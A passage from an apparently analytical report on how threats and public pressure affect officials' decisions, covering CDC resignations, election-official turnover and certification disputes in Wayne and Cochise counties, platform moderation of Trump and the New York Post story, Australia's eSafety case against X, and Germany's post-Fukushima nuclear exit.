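These laws can also outlast any campaign. An official who gives in to pressure can reverse the decision when better evidence arrives, as Chau could have done at the end of his 21 days, but one who has lost the power to issue an order has to persuade the legislature first.

### The CDC in August 2025

Hostility toward health officials continued after the pandemic. In August 2025, a gunman attacked the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta, and investigators linked the shooting to misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Later that month, the White House announced that it had fired the agency's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. A spokesman said she was "not aligned with the President's agenda", while her lawyers argued that the firing was unlawful because only the president could remove her. KFF Health News' *Senior CDC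 Officials Resign After Monarez’s Ouster, Citing Concerns Over Scientific Independence* describes both events.

Four senior officials announced their resignations within days. Two of them, Debra Houry and Demetre Daskalakis, worried about their safety but said they left because of political interference in vaccine policy. They feared the administration had made some decisions before it had the data. Houry said the health department had ordered a CDC review of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, to be removed soon after it was published. Daskalakis said they had learned from a Twitter post that the COVID-19 vaccine schedule for children had changed.

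Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told staff he wanted to restore trust and transparency. An elected president is entitled to set health policy and choose the people who carry it out. But that doesn't require removing evidence from public view, and removing it makes the policy harder to judge. KFF Health News gives no evidence that the shooting led to the dismissal. As in Ward and colleagues' study, threats were part of the background, but the officials who left gave conflict with their superiors as the main reason.

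### How officials dealt with their opponents

Glenn and colleagues also examined how officials responded to opposition during the pandemic. They found 22 examples of officials holding to their course and 25 of officials working with partners, usually colleagues or other health agencies, but none of officials trying to work with organisations that opposed or distrusted them. Officials often asked the public to follow the rules but rarely let people help shape them. Glenn and colleagues generally admire officials who held steady, but warn that holding steady can become a way to avoid necessary change.

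Newspapers prefer dramatic stories, so the sample may miss officials who met their critics quietly. Still, the finding suggests that officials in Quick's county could have asked restaurant owners, the sheriff and sceptical residents which rules they would follow, and what evidence should lead the county to lift those rules, before issuing the order. Some opponents would have refused to take part, and a few might have made threats anyway. But the county might have learned before announcing the order that the sheriff would not enforce it.

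## Election officials and local governments

Nobody can say for certain whether Orange County should have kept its mask order, so it is hard to judge how much harm the pressure did. Election officials face similar pressure, but one of their tasks, certifying the results, has a right answer. State law requires county officials to formally confirm the totals by a set date after the count. Researchers also have records of who has held these jobs since 2000, so they can check how much of the recent turnover began before the threats.

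County clerks, registrars and small boards run most American elections. Few people knew their names until 2020, when Donald Trump and his allies falsely claimed that fraud had cost him the presidency.

### How many officials face threats

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, surveys local election officials every year. Its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026) went to 8,760 officials in January and February, and 834 answered. Of these, 32% had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, and 14% had received threats. About two-thirds of those who received threats were threatened in person, most often at the office, according to the center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). That is about 9% of all respondents.

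The survey's definition of abuse includes offensive comments that upset or belittle someone. A voter calling a clerk an idiot once could therefore count toward the 32%. A single insult is not harassment, so the 14% is a better measure of intimidation.

The overall figure was 38% in 2025. The six-point fall since then is slightly more than sampling error would usually produce, but fewer than one in ten officials answered the 2026 survey, which reached only those still in the job. If the officials who suffered the most abuse resigned during 2025, the figure would have fallen even if people's behavior had not improved.

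Other surveys give higher figures. *Turning the Tide on Turnover*, a report by the political reform advocacy group Issue One, cites a 2024 Reed College survey in which about 60% of election officials had experienced harassment and about 30% had received threats. Only 22% would encourage their children to take up the work, down from 41% in 2020.

### Why more officials are leaving

*Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024* (Ferrer, Thompson and Orey, 2024) uses the names of 18,644 chief election officials in 6,290 counties and towns. It counts turnover when a different person was in charge at the general election four years earlier. By this measure, turnover rose from 28% in 2004 to 39% in 2022. *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (Parks, 2025) reports that it reached 41% in 2024.

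Threats that began in 2020 can't explain earlier departures, such as those in 2012. Even the 2022 figure includes some people who left in 2019, because it covers all departures since the 2018 election. Turnover also rose in both politically competitive and uncompetitive places, and in both conservative and liberal ones. Ferrer and colleagues suggest that an ageing workforce and a more complicated job explain part of the increase.

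The number of elections officials run does not seem to be a cause of turnover. Ferrer, in *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention*, compared jurisdictions with more and fewer election days between 2014 and 2020 and found no significant link with turnover. But each election may have become harder to run, which a count of election days would miss, and the data end before the worst of the hostility.

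Threats look more important when large and small jurisdictions are considered separately. In places with fewer than 100,000 voting-age residents, turnover rose gradually from 27% in 2004 to 40% in 2024, according to States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025). In larger places, turnover was as low as 31% in 2018, then jumped to nearly 46% in 2024. False claims of fraud often focused on large jurisdictions, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if hostility drove people out. However, the pandemic also made elections harder to run in those years and may have strained large offices the most.

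Issue One found a similar pattern in 11 western states between November 2020 and November 2025. At least one chief election official left in 80% of the counties where the 2020 presidential race was decided by five points or less, compared with 40% of those where the margin was over 50 points. About 76% of all departures were voluntary, and 5% followed a lost election.

Some of this gap probably has other causes. Closely contested counties may have had higher turnover before 2020 too, but Issue One has no earlier figures to check this. Arizona, a closely contested state, splits election work between two officials in each county, and Issue One counts a county if either of them leaves. If each official independently had a 50% chance of leaving, a county would have a 75% chance of being counted, compared with 50% for a county with only one official.

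Half of the counties in the West lost a chief election official in five years. This is close to the national rate, which was 41% over four years and would be about 48% over five at the same pace. Only the region's contested counties stand out.

Departures that would count as voluntary also occur in very different circumstances. Joe Gloria ran elections in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. He and his son, who has the same name, received threatening calls and emails, and at the height of the harassment police came to his house every hour. He left in January 2023 for a job with an association of election professionals. Dena Dawson left her post in Lane County, Oregon, after two years because the state had promoted her to run its elections division.

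Election officials were already leaving at a rising rate, and threats have probably added to the rise, mainly in large and closely contested places. As with the health officers who left during the pandemic, the records don't show how many election officials would have stayed if nobody had threatened them.

### Whether new officials make more mistakes

Turnover matters for decisions if the replacements are worse at the job. The best evidence that they are comes from Pennsylvania, where ballot errors such as missing candidates or wrong instructions have become more common since 2019. WHYY's *High turnover risks an increase in mistakes* reports that four of the five counties with the most errors were among those with the highest turnover. In Luzerne County, polling places ran short of ballot paper in the 2022 midterms, and the district attorney, after an investigation, blamed turnover and inexperienced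 staff.

Mistakes can also cause turnover, so an office that has begun to lose experienced people may lose more after each error. In January 2021, Pinal County, Arizona, lost an elections director who had held the job for more than five years. A later director held it for less than seven months, and the county announced his departure days after a programming error led to misprinted ballots. His successor also left after an election with errors in its results.

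Parks reports, however, that nearly 60% of the replacements had worked in elections before and almost 80% had worked in government. Almost nine in ten voters thought the 2024 election was well run, even though turnover among officials was at its highest level in at least 25 years. Voters would have noticed a widespread breakdown, though not most small errors.

Turnover can also change what kind of person holds the office, even if no one threatens a serving official into changing a decision. Cathy Darling Allen ran elections in Shasta County, California, for nearly 20 years. She retired in May 2024 after a diagnosis of heart failure, writing that she could not reduce her stress in the current environment. Her successor resigned within a year, also for health reasons, and the county's supervisors then appointed a man who had embraced fringe theories about rigged elections.

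The November 2026 midterms tested these offices again. Voting ran smoothly in most places, Huseman (2026) reported that night in *Despite fears, voting ran smoothly across the country*. Administrative mistakes caused disruption in Milwaukee and in Leavenworth County, Kansas, and a programming error disrupted the count in Westchester County, New York, but these problems are ordinary for an election of that size.

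The threats continued in the weeks before the vote. More than 100 suspicious letters went to election officials, some containing an unknown substance, according to Votebeat's *More than 100 suspicious letters sent to election officials* (2026). DiMolfetta reported in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (2026) that threats were limited on election day, though a bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at one polling place in Ohio.

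Much of the pressure in 2026 came from the federal government. Days after a judge told the administration to stop threatening election officials, the Justice Department wrote to all 50 states about criminal penalties for failing to preserve election records (Huseman, 2026, *Days before midterms, DOJ sends another warning of criminal prosecution*). Federal agents also visited election offices to press officials to set aside ballots, according to Nissenbaum (2026), *The Trump administration's threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear*. In the Brennan Center's earlier survey, 45% of officials worried about politically motivated investigations and nearly one in four worried about being assaulted.

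The federal intervention that officials feared on Election Day never came. But *Trump threatened to interfere in the midterms* (Huseman, 2026) points out that the margins were decisive, which left little room to dispute the results. A close election would have tested the new officials harder.

### Whether threats change votes

Election administrators mostly carry out rules that others have written. Mayors, councillors and school board members have more discretion, so threats can influence more of their decisions.

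Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative, which studies political violence, has surveyed local elected officials in 13 waves with the polling organisation CivicPulse. It has collected more than 6,500 responses and conducted over 275 interviews. Hostility toward these officials has stayed high since 2022. In the survey for the last quarter of 2024, the initiative found that officials had become less willing to post on social media and to work on controversial topics. A study of voting records would miss this effect because officials who avoid a topic never vote on it.

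In The Fulcrum's *Climate of fear is driving local officials to quit*, Rachel Locke of the University of San Diego describes a study she led in southern California, in which officials were asked directly about their votes. Her team first surveyed 330 officials in San Diego County, just over a quarter of whom answered, and then sent surveys to 785 officials in three counties. Two-thirds of those who answered the second survey had experienced threats or harassment in the previous five years, and 43% said it had made them consider leaving. In interviews, 6% of officials said the climate of fear had led them to change a vote.

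Six per cent is a small share of individuals, but it could affect many boards. If the rate were the same everywhere and members changed their votes independently, about 27% of five-member boards (1 − 0.94⁵) would have at least one member who had changed a vote. That change would alter a decision only where the board was closely divided. Locke does not say how many people were interviewed, so the 6% may represent only a few people.

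In the Brennan Center's national study of state and local officeholders, published in 2024, a little over 40% of state legislators reported threats or attacks within three years. The often-quoted figure of 89% also includes harassment and insults. It is a poor measure of intimidation because almost any politician will have received an insult.

Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention, a government agency, asks more useful questions in its regular survey of elected politicians. It asks separately whether threats, harassment or worry about them made a politician avoid an issue, hesitate over a decision or change one. More politicians report avoiding an issue than being influenced in a decision, which fits the American results.

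All of these figures depend on what officials are willing and able to report. A councillor who gave in to a threat has a strong reason not to admit it, even to herself, and one who made an unpopular decision may find it convenient to blame intimidation. Many could not answer accurately if they tried, just as the football referee who sincerely believes he saw a foul would say the crowd had no effect on him. As in the other surveys, respondents may also not be typical. A changed vote isn't necessarily a worse one either, because officials may have heard a good argument at the same hostile meeting. The 6% is best taken as evidence that threats sometimes change votes, but the true rate is unknown.

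Locke cites a survey in which 69% of mayors knew someone who had decided not to run for office because of threats or fear of violence. The question was indirect, and several mayors may have had the same person in mind, so the figure could be high even if few people were deterred.

### Certification, where the law fixes the answer

Certification avoids the difficulty with self-reports because outsiders can check what officials did against what the law required. *How Elections Are Certified in Battleground States* (Miller Karalunas, 2024) explains that state laws oblige officials to certify and provide remedies if they don't. Officials must confirm that the totals are complete and correctly added. A candidate who suspects fraud can ask for a recount or go to court, where a judge will want evidence.

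In Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, a board of two Democrats and two Republicans met on 17 November 2020, the last day for certifying the presidential election. The motion to certify failed in a tied vote. The Republicans, Monica Palmer and William Hartmann, voted against it because the number of ballots in many Detroit precincts did not match the number of recorded voters. The mismatches were mostly small, and Joe Biden had won Michigan by about 154,000 votes.

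Members of the public then spent hours criticizing the two Republicans at the online meeting. Many accused them of trying to throw out the votes of a mostly Black city. Some of the criticism was substantive. Palmer had said she was open to certifying the rest of the county without Detroit, but Livonia, a mostly white suburb, had similar mismatches. Later that evening both Republicans voted to certify, and the board asked the state to audit the precincts in question.

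The two members then came under pressure from the other side. President Trump telephoned them that night, and the next day they signed statements saying they wanted to withdraw their votes. State officials replied that the law gave the members no way to do so. Palmer's family also received threats.

The first vote in Wayne County was legally wrong, and the second, which followed public anger, was legally right. In Orange County, by contrast, the crowd pushed officials away from the policy that their own evidence supported. A rule excluding the public from the Wayne County meeting would have protected a bad decision, though perhaps not for long, because Michigan law passes the task to a state board if a county fails to finish on time.

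Cochise County, Arizona, had a longer dispute in 2022. Its three supervisors had to certify the midterm results by 28 November. Local residents and activists from elsewhere had been telling them that the voting machines lacked proper accreditation. State officials had already supplied documents showing this was false, but the two Republican supervisors, Tom Crosby and Peggy Judd, voted to postpone the decision until 2 December.

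The secretary of state and a group of retired residents each sued. On 1 December a judge ordered the supervisors to certify that same day. Judd and the board's one Democrat did so, and Crosby did not attend. If the county had missed the state's certification deadline, officials might have left its roughly 47,000 votes out of the state totals. Cochise leans Republican, so the party could have lost a seat in Congress and the post of state schools superintendent. A grand jury indicted Judd and Crosby in 2023, and Judd pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour the following year.

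The supervisors said they were delaying to request more information. Officials often have good reason to do this, but the supervisors already had the information, and nothing they could have learned by 2 December would have changed their duty. The fixed deadline made this easy to see. Without it, a court would have had to decide how long a delay was too long.

By 2026, refusals to certify had become almost routine in some places but had little effect. Every county in Pennsylvania certified its midterm results (Wilkie, 2026, *Midterms are officially over as Pennsylvania certifies results*), and Arizona certified without large protests (Beck, 2026, *Americans done with election conspiracy theories, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes says*). Republicans in six Colorado counties refused to sign, but this made no difference because a majority of each county's board is enough and the state had certified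 the election on 27 November (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*).

David Brown, a Republican in Boulder County, Colorado, said he had no evidence of wrongdoing, but that the board could not check the software or who had handled the ballots. The county party added that the audit covered only races with wide margins. Whether boards should be able to check more is a fair question for the state legislature, but refusing to sign doesn't settle it. The clerk in neighbouring Jefferson County said that neither party had raised any concern about the legitimacy of the results.

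The number of votes needed also affects who is worth threatening. On Wayne County's board of four, either Republican could break the tie, so each was a valuable target for both sides. On a board of three that decides by majority, such as El Paso County's in Colorado, blocking certification takes two votes, so threatening only one member achieves nothing. This is consistent with the *Plata o Plomo?* model, in which a threat is useful only against someone who can deliver what the sender wants.

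These protections work because the law has already made the decision. The director of the health authority, however, can leave the software on, switch it off, or have nurses check its rankings, and no judge could tell her which is correct. A law could still set her a deadline, specify which office takes over if she misses it, and require a majority vote of several people to issue the final order.

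Courts can also correct a decision much more easily than they can keep election staff from leaving. A judge settled Cochise County's certification dispute in one day, but the county's elections director, Lisa Marra, resigned in early 2023 from what she called a "physically and emotionally threatening" working environment. Before the dispute, she had refused the county supervisors' illegal request to hand over the ballots for a full hand count. Issue One found that four more people, including one interim director, had held her post by May 2025.

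## Content moderation: companies and regulators under attack

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts to remove, label or hide. State law specifies when a county board must certify an election and what it must check, but no law specifies what a social media company must do about most posts. Companies mostly follow rules that they wrote themselves and can rewrite in an afternoon. Each change leaves a dated record, so researchers can compare the changes with the criticism that came before them.

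### Bad press and rule changes

A research team based mainly at the University of Zurich collected 19,560 news articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from American and British outlets. It also collected 252 substantial changes the companies made to their user policies between 2007 and 2021. Software classified about a third of the articles as negative.

The team analysed these with a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go before an event such as a relapse. Here the event is a change of rules. Because companies change their rules repeatedly, the model measures time from the latest change and counts the negative articles published since then. It then compares periods of the same length to test whether those with more negative coverage were more likely to end in another change.

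Each extra unit of accumulated negative coverage raised the likelihood that a company would change its rules at any given moment by 6%. In the model, these increases compound, so ten extra units would raise the likelihood by about 79% (1.06¹⁰). The link was strongest in the first three months after a rule change and lasted for about 32 weeks. Articles that criticised a company's policies had no more effect than negative coverage in general, and the company's profits made no clear difference.

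Some other kinds of pressure predicted fewer changes. The likelihood of a change fell by 13% for each unit of news about regulatory action against the company, and by 32% if a competitor had recently changed its rules. These results are hard to interpret because different kinds of coverage tend to rise together, and the model has to separate their effects.

This prediction doesn't prove that bad press caused the changes. If a company leaks its users' data, reporters will write about the leak and the company's lawyers may rewrite the privacy policy. The stories would then predict the new policy even if no executive had read them. The researchers controlled for total news coverage, which should reflect most big events. They also found that rule changes did not lead to more negative coverage, which makes reverse causation less likely. But they accept that an observational study can't settle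 the question.

The study also can't show whether pressure made the rules better, because it counted every substantial change regardless of content, including any that went against what critics wanted. It measured criticism that built up over weeks or months, so it provides little evidence about companies that reverse a decision within two days.

### Governing by shock

Ananny and Gillespie's *Public Platforms* describes how companies respond to more sudden criticism. They define a "public shock" as an incident that draws enough criticism to become widely visible, raises questions about a platform's basic workings, and challenges its owners to behave differently. The company may apologise, wait for attention to move on, or make an exception to its rules.

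Their main example is the ride-hailing company Uber. After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway in October 2012, Uber's software raised fares in response to the extra demand, reportedly to more than double in many cases. Customers accused Uber of exploiting a disaster. Uber first defended the increase as a way to bring out more drivers, then dropped it on 1 November and paid drivers double at its own expense. In 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap fares in emergencies, and extended the cap to the rest of the United States but not abroad. That December, fares in Sydney rose to as much as four times the normal level while people were fleeing the area around a hostage crisis. Uber apologised and offered refunds.

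The critics in New York had identified a real problem, but the fix there did not extend to Sydney. Ananny and Gillespie argue that this is typical, because outcries focus on one incident at one company and fade quickly. An exception can even protect the underlying practice, because once people are arguing about fares during hurricanes, fewer ask whether software should set fares this way at all. An outcry may also use up anger that could have supported lasting regulation.

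The emergency cap also required Uber to decide what counted as an emergency. When a blizzard approached New York, Uber said it would apply the cap only if the authorities declared a state of emergency. Ananny and Gillespie see this as a shrewd way to hand a difficult decision to someone else. It also set a threshold in advance, so Uber's staff no longer had to judge each storm while customers were complaining.

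### Twitter and the New York Post

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Twitter stopped users from posting links to the story or sending them in private messages. It cited its ban on hacked material, although nobody had established that the emails were hacked. Twitter also locked the newspaper's account.

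Republicans accused the company of interfering in the election, and journalists pointed out that the rule could block any story based on leaked documents. That evening Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, called it unacceptable to block links without explaining why. On 15 October Republican senators announced plans to subpoena him. Late that day Twitter narrowed the rule to material shared by hackers or people working with them, and on 16 October it let users share the story. The *Post* refused to delete its original tweets, so its account stayed locked until 30 October.

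Internal messages that Elon Musk released after buying Twitter in 2022 show how uncertain the staff were. One communications employee could not see which policy justified the block. Yoel Roth, the head of site integrity, cited the policy on hacked material and said that the facts were still unclear and the company was being cautious because of what happened in 2016. That year, Russian agents hacked and leaked Democratic Party emails, and critics blamed social media companies for helping to spread them.

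Roth told a congressional committee in February 2023 that Twitter had made a mistake because it wanted to avoid repeating 2016. In an earlier interview, he had said he was never comfortable with removing the story. Both accounts came after news organisations had authenticated many of the emails, so hindsight may have affected them. But they agree with the messages that Twitter was reacting to the previous scandal. Years of criticism had made wrongly leaving material up seem much worse than wrongly removing it.

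Twitter's decision was poor even given what it knew at the time. It could have used a milder option, such as a warning label, but it chose the most restrictive one without evidence that its own rule applied. The outcry led to a better rule. Nobody learned much about the laptop in those two days, but critics explained how the rule would affect ordinary journalism, which Twitter had not properly considered. The senators' threat may have mattered to the company just as much as this criticism, and the public record doesn't show which persuaded it.

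### The suspension of Donald Trump

Twitter and Facebook faced a more urgent decision on 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol while Congress was confirming his defeat. Twitter locked his account for 12 hours and Facebook blocked him for 24. The next day Facebook extended its block indefinitely, with a minimum of two weeks. On 8 January Twitter banned him permanently over two new tweets, one of which said he would not attend Joe Biden's inauguration.

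Both companies were under pressure from politicians, the press and their own staff. Hundreds of Twitter employees had signed a letter demanding action. Internal messages released later show that staff who reviewed one of the tweets on 8 January did not at first think it broke the rule against incitement. Executives decided on the ban within hours. This suggests haste, but Anika Collier Navaroli, who worked on Twitter's safety policies, told congressional investigators that she and others had warned of violence for months and that managers had been reluctant to act. If she is right, the company was slow to act for months while Trump was powerful, and moved quickly only after he had lost the election.

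On 21 January, Facebook referred the Trump case for review to the Oversight Board, an outside panel of lawyers, academics, journalists and others that Facebook set up and funds through a trust. Its rulings on individual cases bind the company. The board received more than 9,000 public comments, extended its deadline to deal with them, and ruled on 5 May.

The board agreed that Facebook had been right to restrict Trump's account, because his posts had praised people who were taking part in violence. But it objected to the penalty as "indeterminate and standardless". Facebook's rules allowed fixed-length suspensions and permanent removal, but not a suspension that would end whenever the company chose. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that its rules allowed. It declined to choose one itself, and criticised the company for imposing a vague penalty and then asking the board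 to resolve it.

In June Facebook set the suspension at two years from 7 January 2021 and published a scale of penalties for public figures who encourage violence during unrest. The board's review therefore turned an improvised penalty into a rule that Facebook could apply to later cases. The review was also limited, because Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about whether the design of its service had amplified Trump's posts.

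Twitter had no such body. In October 2022 Musk promised that a council with a wide range of views would meet before the company restored any major account. Three weeks later he instead asked Twitter's users to vote on whether to restore Trump's account. About 15 million votes came in, 52% in favor, and Musk restored the account the next day. There were good arguments for letting a former president and current candidate speak, but the poll did not test them. The voters had selected themselves, and Musk said that automated accounts were taking part.

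The suspensions still had consequences for the companies years later. After Trump returned to office in 2025, Meta (Facebook's parent company) agreed to pay $25 million and X (formerly Twitter) about $10 million to settle his lawsuits over them.

### Yoel Roth

Roth first became a target in May 2020, when Twitter added a fact-checking label to Trump's tweets about postal voting. An adviser to the president named him on television, and the *New York Post* put his old tweets insulting Trump on its front page, which Trump held up in the Oval Office. Roth then received threats, although he had not made the decision alone.

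The abuse grew worse in December 2022, a month after Roth left the company. Musk posted an extract from Roth's doctoral thesis and misleadingly suggested that Roth wanted children to have access to adult websites. This fits Marwick's description of networked harassment. Roth and his husband fled their home and later sold it.

In a September 2023 essay for the *New York Times*, Roth argued that such attacks are a strategy to make companies and researchers afraid of controversial decisions, rather than outbursts of personal malice, and that the strategy works. He wrote that universities were cutting back misinformation research and that companies were avoiding decisions like those his team had made, because they expected attacks on their employees.

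Roth's critics had a fair point about his old tweets. A company that labels a president's statements should expect questions about the political views of the people who do it. The company could have addressed those questions by giving the decision to a politically mixed panel or publishing its reasons, without anyone needing to know where Roth lived.

It is harder to tell how far the strategy has worked. Social media companies have relaxed their rules since 2022, but they have also changed owners, cut costs and adapted to a new government, and any of these could explain the relaxation. The clearest example of a threat to employees changing a company's decision comes from Russia. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after the authorities had reportedly named individual local staff they would prosecute. The state could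 carry out those threats, so the case shows what intimidation can do at its strongest rather than what an online crowd usually achieves.

### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Unlike companies, which can change their rules to end a controversy, regulators have to apply the law. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, was applying the law when she became the target of one of the best-documented campaigns against any official.

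On the evening of 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in Sydney, and an 11-second video of the stabbing spread online. The next day Inman Grant's office ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing it. X agreed to block them for users with Australian internet addresses. People in Australia could still watch the video through a virtual private network, a service that hides a user's location, so Inman Grant asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts worldwide. The court issued a temporary order to do so on 22 April. Musk had already called her a "censorship commissar", and he criticized her again that day to his 192 million followers.

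There are two counts of the social media mentions that followed. In *Affidavit of Toby Allan Dagg*, Dagg (2024), a senior manager in the commissioner's office, gave the court figures from daily emails sent to the office by Meltwater, a monitoring service. The emails recorded 239 mentions of the commissioner or her office on 15 April and 31,870 on 24 April. Each email covered the previous 24 hours, so the lower figure dates from before the stabbing. In *It's Everyone's Problem*, a Columbia University report, Jankowicz, Gomez-O'Keefe and colleagues (2024) counted 73,694 mentions on X alone on 23 April, compared with a daily average of 145 from April to December 2023.

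The two counts of the peak cover overlapping periods and come from the same service, yet the count for X is more than twice the count for all major networks. Neither document explains the difference, which might come from different search terms, time zones or ways of counting reposts. By either count, mentions of the office grew more than a hundredfold within days. They then fell quickly, but still averaged 2,585 a day between May and mid-June, about 18 times the earlier level.

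Neither figure is a count of abuse, which Jankowicz and colleagues estimated by having an AI model classify 1,054 posts from 22 and 23 April. The model rated 70% as negative. The researchers then searched the remaining posts for a list of slurs and conspiracy terms, which raised the share to 83%. They did not describe a similar check for posts wrongly marked as negative, so the final figure may be too high. "Negative" also includes ordinary criticism. The model rated 10% as threatening, which is closer to a measure of intimidation, though the researchers don't say how accurately it recognised threats.

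Later reports have blurred these distinctions. SBS's *eSafety Commissioner says she's received death threats over social media ban*, published in 2026, links Musk's insult and some 75,000 posts to Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The government announced that ban in September 2024, five months after the surge. SBS also describes 80% of the posts as toxic, harmful and plausible death threats, which conflates negative posts with the much smaller share that were threatening.

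Some of the threats were serious. She told the BBC in *'These aren't just words'* that people had published her children's names and that police had advised her not to travel to the United States. She also said that freedom of information requests to her office had risen by more than 3,000% after campaigners set out to overwhelm it. Handling these requests took staff time that could have gone to complaints from victims of online abuse.

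### Why she dropped the case

On 13 May the judge, Kennett (2024), refused to extend the temporary order in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*. He saw no strong reason to think the removal notice was invalid, and he accepted that blocking Australian addresses did not keep the video from everyone in Australia. But he held that "reasonable steps" did not include removing the posts worldwide. That would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see, and experts for both sides agreed that no American court would enforce such an order.

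Many of the people who wrote to Inman Grant had made the same argument more crudely. An official who dismissed all the messages as abuse would have missed a good legal objection. Kennett also prohibited publication of the names of Inman Grant's employees for two years, because he thought people might harm them. He could do this and still rule against her, because the threats had no bearing on what the law meant.

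eSafety Commissioner Inman Grant ended the court case on 5 June. She said in her statement that she had weighed several considerations, including her other lawsuits, and preferred to have a tribunal review the original notice. She did not mention the abuse. The tribunal case later ended by agreement, and in her *eSafety statement* she left the wider legal question to a government review of the law.

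The eSafety Commissioner was threatened in April and dropped the case in June, but the timing fits the legal explanation better than the idea that the threats worked. She kept the case going through the worst two weeks of abuse and ended it three weeks after a judge found that her main argument would probably fail. She also continued to act against X. The commissioner's *Legal proceedings involving eSafety* records that a court rejected an appeal by the company in July 2025 and that X received a penalty in May 2026, in a separate case about child sexual exploitation material.

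She has since said of her abusers that "the more they target me, the more I dig in". An official who expects more threats has good reason to say this whether or not it is true, because a threat is worth making only if it might work. If it is true, the abuse has still affected her, and digging in can become defensive bolstering, which would make it harder for her to accept valid criticism. The decision to drop the case is some evidence that she could still accept it.

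She also remains in office. In November 2026 she dismissed a claim by four technology companies, including Google and Meta, that a proposed online safety law would amount to censorship (Stan, 2026, *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*). The case shows that one determined official can withstand a very large campaign. It provides no evidence about people who decided not to work for her, or about regulators elsewhere who saw what happened and chose a less powerful opponent.

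### The American visa bans

Some of the pressure on people who regulate social media now comes from the US government. On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. DW lists them as Thierry Breton, a former European Union commissioner; two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse; and the heads of two organisations that study hate speech and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into punishing views they opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025). France and Germany condemned the bans as intimidation.

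The American complaint resembles the objection that succeeded in the Australian court. If European rules lead a company to remove a post everywhere, they affect what Americans can read, and the American government is entitled to object. It could do so through trade talks or by supporting the companies in court. The visa bans instead penalize individuals, and TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans* reports that the State Department said it might add more names if others "do not reverse course". Like the threats in the pandering example, this gives a decision worse consequences for the person who makes it. Breton had left his post more than a year earlier, so serving officials could see that they might be penalized after leaving office.

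European enforcement continued after the bans. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a new investigation of X over sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok. In July a US judge, James Boasberg, cited the First Amendment in halting a visa policy aimed at people accused of helping to censor Americans (Rhodes, 2026, *James Boasberg blocks Trump visa crackdown in free-speech clash*).

The campaigners and researchers on the list are more vulnerable than the Commission, which has thousands of staff and a legal duty to enforce its rules. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, lives in the United States with his family and had to go to court to prevent his arrest and deportation. Groups like his collect much of the evidence that regulators use. If these groups become more cautious, even regulators who have never been threatened may have less evidence on which to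 base their decisions.

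## Technology decisions reversed within days, and how they turned out

Technology decisions made under sudden pressure are easier to judge when they affect things researchers can count, such as deaths, exam grades and vaccinations, than when they change a social media company's rules. People who disagree about free speech will also disagree about whether the new rules are better.

### Germany's older reactors

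On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within four days Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had ordered the seven oldest of Germany's 17 reactors to shut down for three months. Five months earlier, Merkel had extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average, according to The Irish Times' *Merkel in U-turn on nuclear reactor life extensions*. About 250,000 people joined anti-nuclear protests in the weeks after the accident, and elections were approaching in several states. *Germany's reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011), by the Warsaw think tank OSW, called the government's measures mainly a publicity trick to calm voters.

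The government also had a technical reason. *A new energy era begins* explains that the oldest reactors had lower safety standards than later ones, and that some resembled Fukushima's in design. A three-month shutdown could have been a sensible interim measure, since it was reversible and left time for a full decision.

The government asked two panels for advice, and the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan* summarises their findings. In mid-May the Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of technical experts, found that German plants seemed better prepared than Fukushima for floods and power failures. It made no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest reactors for good, according to Umweltbundesamt's *RSK publishes safety review report*. Two weeks later, an Ethics Commission reported that the risks of nuclear power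 might not have changed, but people's perception of them had. It recommended closing every reactor within a decade. Parliament passed a law to do so on 30 June, and the eight reactors already offline never restarted.

The haste caused legal trouble. A court later found that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully by shutting the Biblis plant without consulting its operator, RWE (World Nuclear News, *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*). Germany's Constitutional Court allowed the nuclear exit but ruled that the power companies deserved compensation. They received €2.4 billion (Clean Energy Wire, *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*).

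### What the nuclear exit cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had kept running. They used about 4.5 million hourly records from power plants and border connections to train a machine-learning model to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, weather, fuel costs and other conditions. They then ran the model for 2010 to 2017 with and without the closures.

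The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports and gas most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They valued each life at $7.9 million, so these deaths account for $8.7 billion of a total cost of roughly $12 billion a year. Climate damage added $1.8 billion and higher operating costs $1.6 billion. They estimated the benefit of fewer accidents and less nuclear waste at $0.2 billion.

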